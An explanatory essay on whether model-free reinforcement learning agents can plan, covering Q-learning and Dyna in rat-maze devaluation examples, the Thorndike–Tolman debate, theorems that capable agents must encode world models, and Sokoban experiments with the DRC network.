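# Whether model-free reinforcement learning can plan, and what animal learning experiments show about internal representation

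## What "model-free", "planning" and "internal representation" mean

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, which may be a computer program, a robot or an animal, can improve its behaviour from the rewards that follow its actions. Engineers use it to train programs that play games and control machines, and psychologists and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe how animals learn. Its methods are divided into model-based and model-free. A model-based agent has a model, either learned or supplied, that predicts the results of its actions, and it uses those predictions to choose actions or to train itself. A model-free agent has no component built or trained to predict the environment, and learns directly from the rewards it has experienced.

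Planning, in the ordinary sense of thinking ahead before acting, has traditionally been associated with model-based methods. Some researchers now argue that a system can learn to plan even if its training involved no model. Psychologists have similarly debated for about a century whether a rat that runs reliably to food has learned a set of movements or where the food is. Much of the disagreement in both fields comes from people using the same words for different things.

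### States, rewards and values

At each moment the agent is in some state, such as a position in a maze. It takes one of the actions available in that state, receives a reward (a number, which may be zero or negative) and moves to a new state. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* gives the standard formal description: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the state each action leads to, and a reward function R that gives the reward for each transition.

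A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Often the agent cannot observe the full state, so *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy more generally, as a rule that gives each action a probability based on the agent's task and everything it has observed and done so far. The value of a state or an action is the total future reward the agent can expect from it. Values are useful because reward often arrives late, as in chess, where a good move may bring no reward until the game ends forty moves later.

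Suppose a rat is in a maze with one choice point. The left arm leads to food pellets, which are worth 4 to the rat, and the right arm leads to sugar water, which is worth 3. After enough trips, the rat goes left.

Q-learning, a model-free method that Watkins introduced in 1989, would get it there by keeping one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. After every step it makes one correction:

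Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest recorded value of any action available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward received plus the discounted future reward the agent now expects, minus what it had expected before. The learning rate α sets how much of that error the method corrects at each step.

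In the rat's maze a trip ends at the food, so there is no later value to include and the error is the reward minus the expectation. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of zero, the value of going left is 0.4 after one trip and 0.76 after two, and it approaches 4 with more trips. This is a cached value, meaning one stored from past reward without a record of the outcome that earned it. Some model-free methods keep no such values and adjust the policy directly, making an action more probable when more reward than usual follows it. These methods also have no predictor of the environment.

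A model-based learner stores different things. It keeps an estimate of T and an estimate of R, and works out the value of an action from the two:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The sum runs over every state s′ that the action might lead to, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability of arriving there. In the everyday example from *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, T encodes that turning left at an intersection leads to Cedar Street, and R encodes how desirable Cedar Street is. For the rat, T encodes that left leads to pellets and right to sugar water, and R is 4 for pellets and 3 for sugar water.

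As long as nothing changes, the two learners eventually behave alike. Q-learning with a table of values provably converges on the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. An observer therefore can't tell which kind of learner a well-trained rat is by watching it run left.

### When the pellets lose their worth

Suppose an experimenter makes the pellets worthless to the rat without letting it back into the maze, for instance by making it ill after it eats some in its home cage. The rat then returns to the choice point.

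A model-based learner turns right at once, without needing to try the left arm again. Its estimate of R now gives pellets a value of 0, and its estimate of T still has pellets at the end of the left arm, so the formula gives 0 for left and 3 for right.

A rat with cached values goes left because its stored value for left is still 4. It finds something worthless, so the prediction error is −4, and at a learning rate of 0.1 the value drops to 3.6. That is still more than 3, the value for right, so the rat goes left again. The value falls to 3.24 after the second trip and 2.92 after the third, and then the rat turns right. A faster learning rate shortens the delay (at 0.5, the rat makes one wasted trip) and a slower one lengthens it (at 0.01, it makes 29). No learning rate removes the delay, because the rule changes the value of going left only when the rat goes left.

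Drummond and Niv's *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* explains why this limitation applies to cached values in general. A cached value is the sum of all the rewards the agent expects to follow, and the algorithm does not store the parts of the sum. Suppose the 4 had come from a crumb worth 1 halfway down the left arm and pellets worth 3 at the end. The rat would still have stored only the 4, so if it learned that the pellets had gone bad, it could not tell how much to subtract. Changes in the route cause the same problem. In their example, someone who hears that the road home is blocked can replan immediately with a model, but cached values change only after the person encounters the roadblock.

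Model-based choice, however, takes time and computation because the agent has to search through possible courses of action, and the errors of an imperfect model accumulate the further ahead it looks. Model-free choice can be as simple as picking the action with the highest value in a table, which takes almost no time or computation. An agent with limited time might reasonably use both methods.

### Training, content and use

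"Model-free" describes how Q-learning trains well enough, but people also use the word to describe what a trained system contains and how it chooses actions, which causes much of the confusion. These are three separate questions: whether the training method used a model, whether the trained system contains one, and whether the system uses that model to choose actions.

*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes the model-free strategy as having no representation of the environment's causal structure, meaning its transitions and rewards. This is true by construction for a table of cached values, which holds only one number for each state and action. But the same description also allows function approximation in place of the table, which today usually means a neural network. The claim is not true by construction for a large network, because it can represent much more than values. If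 predicting the consequences of actions helps the network earn reward, training on reward alone might produce a network that predicts them. Nobody can tell whether this has happened by inspecting the training rule.

"World model" is used just as loosely. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a narrow usage, meaning a learned transition function together with a reward predictor, with a much broader one that covers general-purpose simulators for reasoning about what would happen if things were different. Zhu notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. To ask what a trained system has inside it, it is enough to define a world model as information sufficient to predict the next state from the present state and action. The model is explicit if it is a separate component, as T and R are for the model-based rat, and implicit if the weights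 of a policy or value network encode it.

An agent can also have a model without consulting it when it chooses an action. A clear example is Dyna, an architecture that Sutton (1990) describes in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. In Dyna-Q, the version based on Q-learning, the agent takes a real step, applies the Q-learning update to the result, and records in a model which state and reward followed from that state and action. Before the next real step, it runs some simulated ones. For each, it picks a state and action it has tried before, looks up what the model predicts, and applies the same Q-learning update as if the step had really happened. When it chooses a real action, it takes the one with the highest cached value, except for an occasional random choice to explore.

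The simulated steps can save a lot of real experience. In a standard demonstration with a 47-square maze, plain Q-learning takes about 25 runs to reach near-best performance. With five simulated steps after each real one, the agent needs about five runs, and with fifty it needs three.

Sutton called this "execution-time planning", because the simulation runs while the agent is acting in the world. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) instead distinguishes decision-time planning, in which the agent predicts and evaluates future consequences to select its immediate action, from background planning, in which it uses a model during training to improve its policy or values. Dyna's simulated steps are background planning, and the paper's proposed definition of planning deliberately excludes them.

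This affects how we interpret experiments. Suppose the rat is a Dyna learner whose model records that left leads to pellets and, separately, what pellets are worth. The pellets go bad while the rat is in its home cage. Three simulated left turns lower the cached value from 4 to 2.92, and on its next real trip the rat immediately turns right without looking ahead at the choice point. An observer couldn't distinguish it from a rat that stopped there and worked out the consequences. An immediate change of behaviour is therefore decent evidence that the animal has some sort of model, but much weaker evidence about when the animal uses it.

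The table compares these cases. MuZero is a game-playing program from DeepMind that learns a model and searches through it before each move.

| System | Did training use a model? | Does the trained system contain one? | Does it use one to choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table | No | No | No |
| Dyna-Q | Yes | Yes, as a separate component | No, it picks from cached values |
| MuZero | Yes | Yes, as a separate component | Yes, by search |
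| Neural network with model-free training | No | Open | Open |

### What counts as planning

According to Bush and colleagues, past work in reinforcement learning has usually defined planning as using an explicit world model to select the actions with the best predicted long-term consequences. MuZero meets this definition because it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many sequences of moves inside the model and devotes most of its computation to the promising ones. The definition is easy to apply to artificial agents, since their engineers know whether they built a model. But it rules out planning in any network without a separate model, whatever happens inside the network, so it settles whether model-free agents can plan without examining them. It is also awkward to apply to animals, because their brains have no labelled components that would show whether they contain a model.

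Bush and colleagues wanted to examine a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban without a model, so they needed something looser. They take a plan to be a sequence of potential future actions, and count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

1. it forms plans;
2. it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
3. the plans influence what it does.

Bush and colleagues argue that their definition of planning stays close to what other fields already mean by the word. Classical artificial intelligence treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In neuroscience, Mattar and Lengyel define it as selecting actions based on the desirability of their outcomes. Bush and colleagues still require the agent to predict consequences, and drop only the requirement that the predictions come from an explicit model.

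That "somehow" needs a strict reading, because a cached value is also a prediction in a sense. The 4 stored for going left is a forecast of how much reward will follow. If such a forecast were enough, any Q-learner could be described as comparing two very short plans by their predicted consequences, and the definition would exclude almost nothing. The natural fix is to take "consequences" to mean events or states of the world, whose worth is assessed afterwards. On that reading, the model-based rat meets all three conditions in a simple way. It predicts that left leads to pellets, which are worth nothing, and right to sugar water, which is worth 3, so it goes right. The rat with cached values fails the second condition because it predicts an amount of reward, not pellets.

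Some researchers question the sharp line between the two families. Steve Byrnes, who researches brain-like artificial intelligence, remarks in an aside in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* that model-free learning is just model-based learning "with a dead-simple model", so the distinction is not fundamental. In 2024 he marked the whole post as deprecated, with kernels of truth but lots of mistakes, so the remark is weak evidence of his considered view. In *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, Collins and Cockburn (2020) discuss psychology and neuroscience, where researchers often explain human learning by two separable systems, one model-based and one model-free. They acknowledge that this picture has had many benefits but warn that it can distort the questions researchers ask.

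There is some support for treating the difference between model-free and model-based learning as one of degree. Dyna applies the same update to real and simulated experience. Zhu points out that a policy, which predicts the next action given the situation, and a forward model, which predicts the next observation given the action, are both conditional distributions that one could derive from a single joint distribution over actions and future observations. There are also intermediate methods, such as the successor representation, which stores a forecast of the states the agent will visit separately from their rewards. But a difference of degree can still be large. Even if Byrnes is right that a cached value is a very simple model, it predicts only one quantity, so the rat that relies on it walks to the worthless pellets three more times.

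The idea of a model-free learner that plans is coherent if "model-free" describes how the system is trained and "planning" describes what it does once trained. Whether such learners exist is an empirical question.

### Thorndike, Tolman and what the animal represents

Psychologists had a version of this dispute before computers existed. Edward Thorndike held that instrumental learning, in which the animal's own action produces the outcome, consists of forming stimulus-response associations, which link a situation directly to a response. His Law of Effect states that actions that have led to reward become more likely. As Drummond and Niv describe his position, the reward strengthens the association but does not become part of what the animal learns. A rat rewarded with food pellets for turning left at a choice point acquires a tendency to turn left there, but that tendency includes no representation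 of the pellets.

Edward Tolman, whose *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* appeared in 1932, thought that animals learn what leads to what. In his view, a rat in a maze learns that turning left produces pellets, and it turns left because it expects pellets and wants them. He thought that with enough experience the rat acquires a "cognitive map" of the whole maze.

If Tolman is right, Drummond and Niv explain, behaviour should change when the outcome loses its value or when the action stops producing it. Thorndike's account predicts that an established response will persist in both cases until further experience in the situation itself weakens it. Psychologists designed their latent learning and outcome devaluation experiments to test contrasts of this kind. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues later matched flexible, goal-directed behaviour to model-based learning and habit to model-free learning.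 They also proposed that the brain runs both and relies, for each decision, on whichever gives the more certain estimate, in which case Thorndike and Tolman could each be right about some of a rat's behaviour.

Tolman claims, and Thorndike denies, that the animal has an internal representation of the outcome. An internal representation is an inner state that stands for an event, place or outcome and guides behaviour because of what it stands for. Brain activity that reliably accompanies pellets but has no effect on the rat's behaviour would not qualify. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* points out that model-free learners, like model-based ones, represent states, actions and the values of actions. Only model-based learners represent the links between states, and so where an action leads.

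The match between Thorndike's animal and the Q-learner is not exact either. A pure stimulus-response association contains no expectation, while a cached value is an expectation of how much reward is coming, and a Q-learner registers an error when less arrives. "The animal expects something" can therefore mean that it expects an amount of reward or that it expects a particular outcome, such as pellets. Suppose the experimenter replaces the pellets in the left arm with a new food that the rat likes exactly as much. A learner with only cached values expected 4 and received 4, so its prediction error is zero and nothing in it changes. A rat that had expected pellets would have reason to be surprised.

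## Proofs that capable agents must encode a model of their environment

One way to find out whether a network trained on reward alone contains a model is to reason from what it can do, without inspecting its internals. If an agent succeeds at enough different tasks, perhaps it must have information about what its actions lead to. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument precise by proving that an observer who can pose enough goals to a sufficiently capable agent can reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

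### What the proof assumes

The environment is a controlled Markov process, which has states, actions and transition probabilities but no rewards, because the agent receives its goals separately. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. There are finitely many states and at least two actions, the probabilities never change, and the agent sees the full state. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which rules out irreversible events. A level of Sokoban violates this condition, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out.

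A sub-goal is a set of acceptable states, or of states paired with actions, that the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is its depth, n. Goals can also offer alternatives, as in one of the paper's examples, where a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent is a deterministic policy, which means that it always returns the same action for the same goal and history.

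Richens and colleagues measure competence by a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any policy could achieve. An agent with δ = 0 is optimal, and one with δ = 0.9 succeeds at least a tenth as often as an optimal agent would. The proof does not depend on how the agent learned or what it is built from.

### How an either-or goal reveals a probability

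Suppose a robot has to deal with a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. An observer who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- **Few openings:** begin with a push, then make ten attempts at the door, of which at most k succeed.
- **Many openings:** begin with some other action, say a beep, then make ten attempts, of which more than k succeed.

The robot can succeed by achieving either alternative, but its first action commits it to one. It can't influence how often the door opens, so its best choice is the more likely alternative. When k is 6, the chance of more than six openings is 65%, so a perfect robot beeps. When k is 7, the chance of at most seven openings is 62%, so it pushes. The observer raises k by one at a time, sees the robot's choice change at 7, and divides 7 by the ten attempts to estimate P as 0.7. Repeating this for every state, action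 and next state gives the whole transition function.

An imperfect robot may flip too early or too late. With δ = 0.9, it may choose the less likely alternative only if that alternative is at least a tenth as likely as the other. For ten attempts, the flip can then come anywhere from 5 to 9, so the observer learns little from it. For a hundred attempts, it must come between 64 and 76. The proportion of openings varies less as the number of attempts grows, so a badly wrong choice becomes very unlikely to succeed. For example, the chance of at most 50 openings in a hundred is below one in ten thousand, and a robot that chose that alternative would not meet even this lax standard.

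### How accurate the recovered model must be

Theorem 1 puts a limit on the observer's error. If P̂ is the estimate of P, then for any n above 1:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof starts from the value of k at which the choice flips. By the definition of δ, the probability that the number of successes is at or below this value must be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), and so must the probability that it is at or above this value. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which limits how likely a random quantity is to fall far from its average, then implies that this value is close to the average number of successes. Each attempt uses two sub-goals and the opening action uses one, so a depth of 51 allows 25 attempts.

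For a transition with P = 0.5, the estimate from a perfect agent at depth 51 has an error of at most 0.1. With δ = 0.9, the bound at the same depth is about 0.32, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.82. Increasing the depth to 501 reduces the bound to 0.1 again. Longer goals therefore make up for a high failure rate, and Richens and colleagues conclude that even an agent with δ close to 1 must have learned a highly accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

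The conclusion follows, but such an agent is more reliable than it sounds, because small shortfalls usually compound. Suppose a robot's chance of achieving each sub-goal is 99% of the best possible, and the shortfalls multiply. Over 501 sub-goals, its chance of success drops to about 0.7% of the best possible, far below the 10% required when δ = 0.9. To stay above 10%, it must lose less than half a percent per sub-goal on average.

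The bound is also weak for rare events. For a perfect agent at depth 51, the error bound on a transition with probability 0.01 is about 0.02, twice the probability. So an agent could meet the standard without having learned that the event can happen.

### Why immediate goals reveal nothing

Theorem 1 gives no useful bound at depth 1, and Theorem 2 shows that no proof could give one for myopic agents, which pursue only goals that they must achieve immediately after their first action. Even if a myopic agent is optimal for every such goal, the observer can't use its policy to exclude any value from 0 to 1 for any transition probability.

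The reason is that the agent only has to rank its actions. If pushing the door opens it more often than kicking it, the robot pushes, whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. The formal proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects. Every policy is optimal there, so any choices the observer sees are consistent with any value of P. Excluding exact ties would not help, since tiny differences between actions can produce the same rankings. Deeper goals avoid this problem because the robot has to compare different numbers of openings of the same door, and the point at which its choice changes depends on P.

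However, Theorem 2 is about an agent's choices, and an agent may store more than anyone could infer from them. For example, a Q-learner might earn a reward of 1 if a push takes it through the door at the next step, and 0 otherwise. With enough practice, its cached value for pushing converges on 0.7, the transition probability. Someone with access to the robot's table of values could read that probability there, even though nobody could infer it from the robot's immediate choices.

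### Recovering a model from agents that break the rules

Richens and colleagues tried the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of random exploration, from 500 to 10,000 steps. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals (δ = 1), so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them.

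The experiment used a simpler question than the proof. The agent had to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. For the sticky door, the chance of ten openings in a row is 2.8%, compared with 9% for two failures in a row and 2.7% for three. A perfect robot therefore prefers two failures to ten openings, and ten openings to three failures. Taking the midpoint of 2.5 failures and solving P¹⁰ = (1 − P)²·⁵ gives an estimate of 0.72 for P, the chance that the door opens.

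The average error over all transitions was as follows:

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper questions reduce the error at first, but beyond a depth of about 100, only more experience reduces it much further. An agent with 500 steps of experience has tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about five times, so the remaining error probably comes from what the agent learned rather than from the extraction method. Richens and colleagues also ranked agents by the greatest depth at which their average failure rate stayed within 0.04. The error fell roughly as the inverse square root of that depth, as the worst-case bound would suggest.

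This is good evidence that the method tolerates agents with serious gaps in their competence. However, these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its exploration and used them to calculate its choices. The extraction algorithm used only those choices as input and recovered a model that the agent already had, so the result is no evidence that a model emerges in an agent built without one.

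### Agents that randomise or cannot see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the original assumptions, that the agent is deterministic and that it sees the full state.

Randomised agents still have to encode the transition probabilities, but only if δ is below one half. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between few and many openings does at least half as well as a perfect one, whatever the door is like, so it reaches δ = 0.5 on these goals without any information about the door. A deterministic robot can't hedge this way. The result for δ = 0.9 therefore doesn't apply to agents that randomise, which are common in reinforcement learning. The error bound is also looser, since for P = 0.5 and a depth of 51, Cifuentes's bound for a perfect agent is about 0.18, compared with 0.1 in the original theorem.

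The result for partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states and have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it as often as required. Its only real decision is its first action, and to choose it the agent needs to know how likely the door is to open. Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so, and that the result might not hold if taking time were penalised. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent in a world where everything looks the same would not need the transition probabilities.

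Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* assumes that episodes restart, so that an observer can recreate a situation and query the agent again. Under that assumption, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough set of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. Such a model is closer to what one would want from an agent that observes only part of its environment.

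The blind agent also shows that the original proof depends little on an agent's ability to navigate. Each goal in the proof is close to a direct question about a single probability, so it is not surprising that an agent that answers these questions well has the information.

### How much competence is realistic

Theorem 1 requires competence on every goal up to depth n, and Cifuentes calculates that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with n. The proof uses far fewer, only about one per attempt for a given transition, but each either-or goal has to list every possible order of success and failure. With 25 attempts, there are over 33 million. Cifuentes shows that goals with just two alternatives, like the runs of successes and failures in the experiment, are enough for deterministic agents with δ below one half, and that the error then shrinks faster as the depth grows.

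In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to measuring agents by a single failure rate for all goals, because real agents are good at some things and bad at others. They consider deterministic agents that choose actions using only the current state and the goal. If such an agent is not optimal, then for any δ below 1 there is a goal, at some depth, on which it does worse than δ allows. One weak transition can invalidate a worst-case guarantee even if the agent never needs that transition for its usual tasks.

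This limits what we can conclude from Theorem 1 about real agents, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem is about a fixed depth and Richens and colleagues allow agents to use their history. Lu and colleagues do undermine the idea of a flawed agent that keeps the same failure rate while its goals grow without limit, and that idea is what makes the claim about unreliable agents so impressive.

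Their alternative certifies one transition at a time, using only goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone. For δ below one half, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

An agent can pass the test for the sticky door and fail it for the lift. The drawback is that the second term does not shrink as the goals get longer. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it stays at about 0.03.

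In an unfamiliar environment, an observer could use these methods to estimate P but would have no guarantee that the estimate is accurate. To check an agent's failure rate, the observer has to know the best achievable chance of success, and for the door goals that depends on P itself. The certification algorithm of Lu and colleagues takes the true probability as an input and checks the agent's choices against it, so it can be used to audit an agent in a known environment.

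### Earlier theorems about agents and models

"Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", published by Conant and Ashby in 1970, introduced the good regulator theorem. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem proves only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible (minimises its entropy) must have a deterministic policy. The policy then counts as a model because it assigns an action to each state. But a policy that assigns the same action to every state also meets this criterion, so a valve stuck in one position could count as a model of its boiler. Theorem 1 avoids this problem because it yields numerical predictions about the environment, which can be right or wrong.

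Representation theorems, such as the one Leonard Savage published in 1954, start from choices that satisfy certain axioms of rationality and construct beliefs and preferences that would explain those choices. The beliefs need not be true. Richens and colleagues note that one may be able to assign a world model even to an agent that acts purely at random, which didn't need to learn one.

In a more closely related 2024 result, Richens and Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, meaning one that records which variables influence which. That is more than Theorem 1 requires. Suppose two lamps in a room always light together because one is wired to the other. To pursue goals in this room, an agent only needs to know how its actions affect the pair. If an electrician might rewire one of the lamps, the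 agent also needs to know which lamp controls the other, and it generally can't work that out from the transition probabilities alone.

### Is there a model-free path to general agents?

Richens and colleagues head one part of their discussion "No model-free path to general agents". The heading is correct if "model-free" describes an agent that never acquires a model in any form, but not if it describes the training. The theorem applies to any sufficiently competent agent, including one that learned from reward alone, and the paper suggests extracting world models from capable model-free agents. If model-free training ever produces an agent this competent, the theorem implies that the agent has learned the transition probabilities during training.

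The theorem weakens one motive for model-free methods, the hope of avoiding the difficulty of learning how the world works. Richens and colleagues take this as a reason to build explicit models and work on the problem directly. That may be good advice, but it depends on which kind of training acquires the information more efficiently, and the proof does not compare them. Zhu writes that learning the dynamics can help an agent improve its policy, but that an explicit dynamics model is not always necessary. Both claims can be true, since Theorem 1 concerns information that may be entirely implicit.

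"Intelligence without representation", Rodney Brooks's 1991 essay, is a well-known defence of doing without models. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from a loop of perceiving and acting without explicit representations. A robot that steers round a chair by looking at it does not need to predict where the chair will be. This works less well for the sticky door. The robot has to commit itself with its first action, and it cannot learn just by looking how often the door will open over the next hundred pushes, so it needs information from earlier experience. The theorem is compatible with Brooks's claim about explicit representations and with his case for robots with a narrow range of tasks, but it rules out competence across these long either-or goals without information about how the world responds.

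The theorem does not apply to agents with a single goal, such as a rat that has learned to turn left for pellets. In an environment with 20 states, a policy that depends only on the present state and serves one goal is a list of 20 actions, and many different environments share the same list. Richens and colleagues suggest that their result is relevant to how animals came to have models. An animal that had to solve either-or navigation problems at the first attempt, perhaps because a mistake would kill it, would need a model even without special pressure from social life or uncertain food. This suggestion depends on animals being that competent across that range of problems, which the theorem cannot establish.

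### Encoding a model and using one

Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. An agent that only looks up its actions in a table illustrates the difference. The experimental environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 attempts at each, k can take 26 values, so a table of 52,000 opening actions would answer every question used in the proof at depth 51. If the answers are optimal, an observer can recover each transition probability to within 0.1.

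The table therefore encodes a world model, at least approximately. But when someone gives the agent a goal, it finds the right row and reads off an action, without forming a plan or predicting consequences. The observer calculates the probabilities from the entries, and may be the only one who ever uses them. The table also has no internal representation of the door, because that would require an inner state that guides the agent's choice because it stands for the door.

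A table that covered all goals and histories would be impossibly large for any interesting environment, so a comparably capable real agent would have to compress the information. A compact model with a planning procedure is one way to do that, and plausibly the most efficient, though the theorem does not support that guess. To show that a network relies on what it encodes, researchers have to change its internal activity and see whether its actions change accordingly, as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban network.

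## How networks trained without a model behave on planning puzzles

Researchers looked for signs of planning in how networks behaved before they searched inside the networks for plans. They needed tasks in which looking ahead helps but memorised responses don't. Much of this work uses the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Why Sokoban?

The player moves up, down, left or right on a walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner that isn't a target loses the level.

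Greedy play can also lose a level. Suppose one target lies at the bend of a narrow passage, and the passage leads to a room with another box and its target. A player who fills the bend first quickly gets a box onto a target, but that box can't move again and it blocks the way to the room. The player has to finish the room first, even though the first reward comes later.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) gave agents 1 point for getting a box onto a target, −1 for taking one off, 10 for finishing the level and a small penalty for every move. They trained agents on up to 900,000 levels and tested them on separate ones, so no agent could succeed by memorising solutions. They also built two harder sets, a medium one of levels that a small trained network failed ten times with its memory wiped before every move, and a hard one of levels that a larger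 network failed ten times.

### The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM

Some earlier networks for such puzzles had the structure of a planning algorithm, such as a search tree, built into them. Guez and colleagues built their Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, from standard parts without such a structure. Its main features are a memory laid out like the board and several rounds of computation before each move.

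Each layer of the DRC stores a set of numbers for every square. To update a square, the layer combines the current image of the board with the numbers stored for that square and its neighbours, using the same learned weights everywhere. Learned gates control how much of the old content the layer keeps. DRC(3,3), the version that worked best across most tasks, has three layers and runs through them three times per move, feeding the top layer's output back into the bottom one. The network therefore makes nine layer updates before each move, and it keeps its memory for the next move. A final block converts the memory into a probability for each action and an estimate, v, of the total reward to come.

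The training is model-free. The algorithm compares v with g, the reward that followed an action, and changes the weights in proportion to

(g − v) ∇ log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability that the network gave to the action, and ∇ log π(a) is the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest. Actions that turn out better than estimated therefore become more probable.

### Behavioural signs of planning

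Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly, and decided to judge planning by its effects. They proposed that a planning agent should generalise to new situations, learn from little data, and perform better when given more time to compute before acting.

On new levels of ordinary difficulty, DRC(3,3) beat every other network they trained, including those designed for planning:

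| System | Built-in planning structure | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep network without memory | None | 14% | 96% |
| CNN, a simpler network without memory | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulation with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM, with memory not laid out like the board | None | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Search tree | 1% | 57% |
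| VIN | Value iteration | 12% | 56% |

The final scores are weaker evidence of planning than they look. The ResNet solved 96% of the levels even though it computes each move in a single pass, so either one pass is enough for planning or most ordinary levels don't need much planning. On the harder sets, the best DRC agents solved 95% of medium levels and 80% of hard ones.

Guez and colleagues also took agents trained on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with up to seven. With seven boxes, the success rate fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and by 18.5% for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one round per move. The previously reported fall for I2A was 34%.

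These levels had more boxes but the same grid, because the DRC's final block accepts only one board size. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and replaced this block with simple readouts that work on any size. The readouts matched the original block's choices only about 80% of the time. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the original in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 levels within the original size. In a separate test on long zigzag corridors, the network solved every level up to 15 squares wide and failed from 16 upwards, however much extra computation it had.

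Guez and colleagues tested learning from little data by limiting the number of different training levels and letting the agents repeat them. With 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3)'s success rate was 6.5 points lower on new levels than on training levels, and DRC(1,1)'s was 33.5 points lower. DRC(3,3)'s small drop is good evidence against memorisation, but "little data" here means few different puzzles, as the agents still practised for many millions of moves.

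### Extra computation before the first move

In the thinking-time test, the experimenter replaces a trained network's first few actions with ones that do nothing, so the board stays the same while the network keeps updating its memory. Up to ten such steps raised the DRC's success on medium levels by about 5%, while a simple LSTM did not improve. Taufeeque and colleagues found a gain of 4.7% from six steps and a slight decline beyond sixteen. The gain was larger on levels with longer solutions.

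The network solved some levels only when it had six extra steps of computation. When it attempted these levels without the extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early. This is the kind of greedy mistake that blocks the passage in the example above, and the extra computation prevented it.

The DRC also delays without any intervention, sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box even though every move reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such circles on medium levels, most of which began within the first five moves. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of those early circles. When they replaced a circle with an equal number of waiting steps, the network then followed its original route for at least 30 moves on at least 60% of levels. They also trained new agents with a waiting action that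 carried a smaller penalty than moving, and waiting replaced much of the circling.

The circles therefore seem to help by giving the network more rounds of computation, and training on reward alone was enough to produce them. Some are probably accidental, since neither waiting at the start nor a waiting action with a small penalty eliminated them.

### Comparisons with agents that have a model

Explicit search can still solve more of the hardest levels if given much more time. Guez and colleagues report that a DRC with nine layers solved 80% of the hard set in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% in ten hours.

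Agents that learn a model have done both better and worse than the DRC. *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) describes an agent that learns both a model and how to use it, taking 19 simulated steps before each real one. After 20 million steps of training, Thinker solved 88% of ordinary levels, the DRC 80%, and MuZero and the other systems tested at most 21%. After 50 million steps, Thinker solved 95%, the DRC 93%, and the others at most 45%. A network of similar design, trained by the same algorithm as Thinker but without access to a model, solved 56.7%, so the model helped Thinker a great deal.

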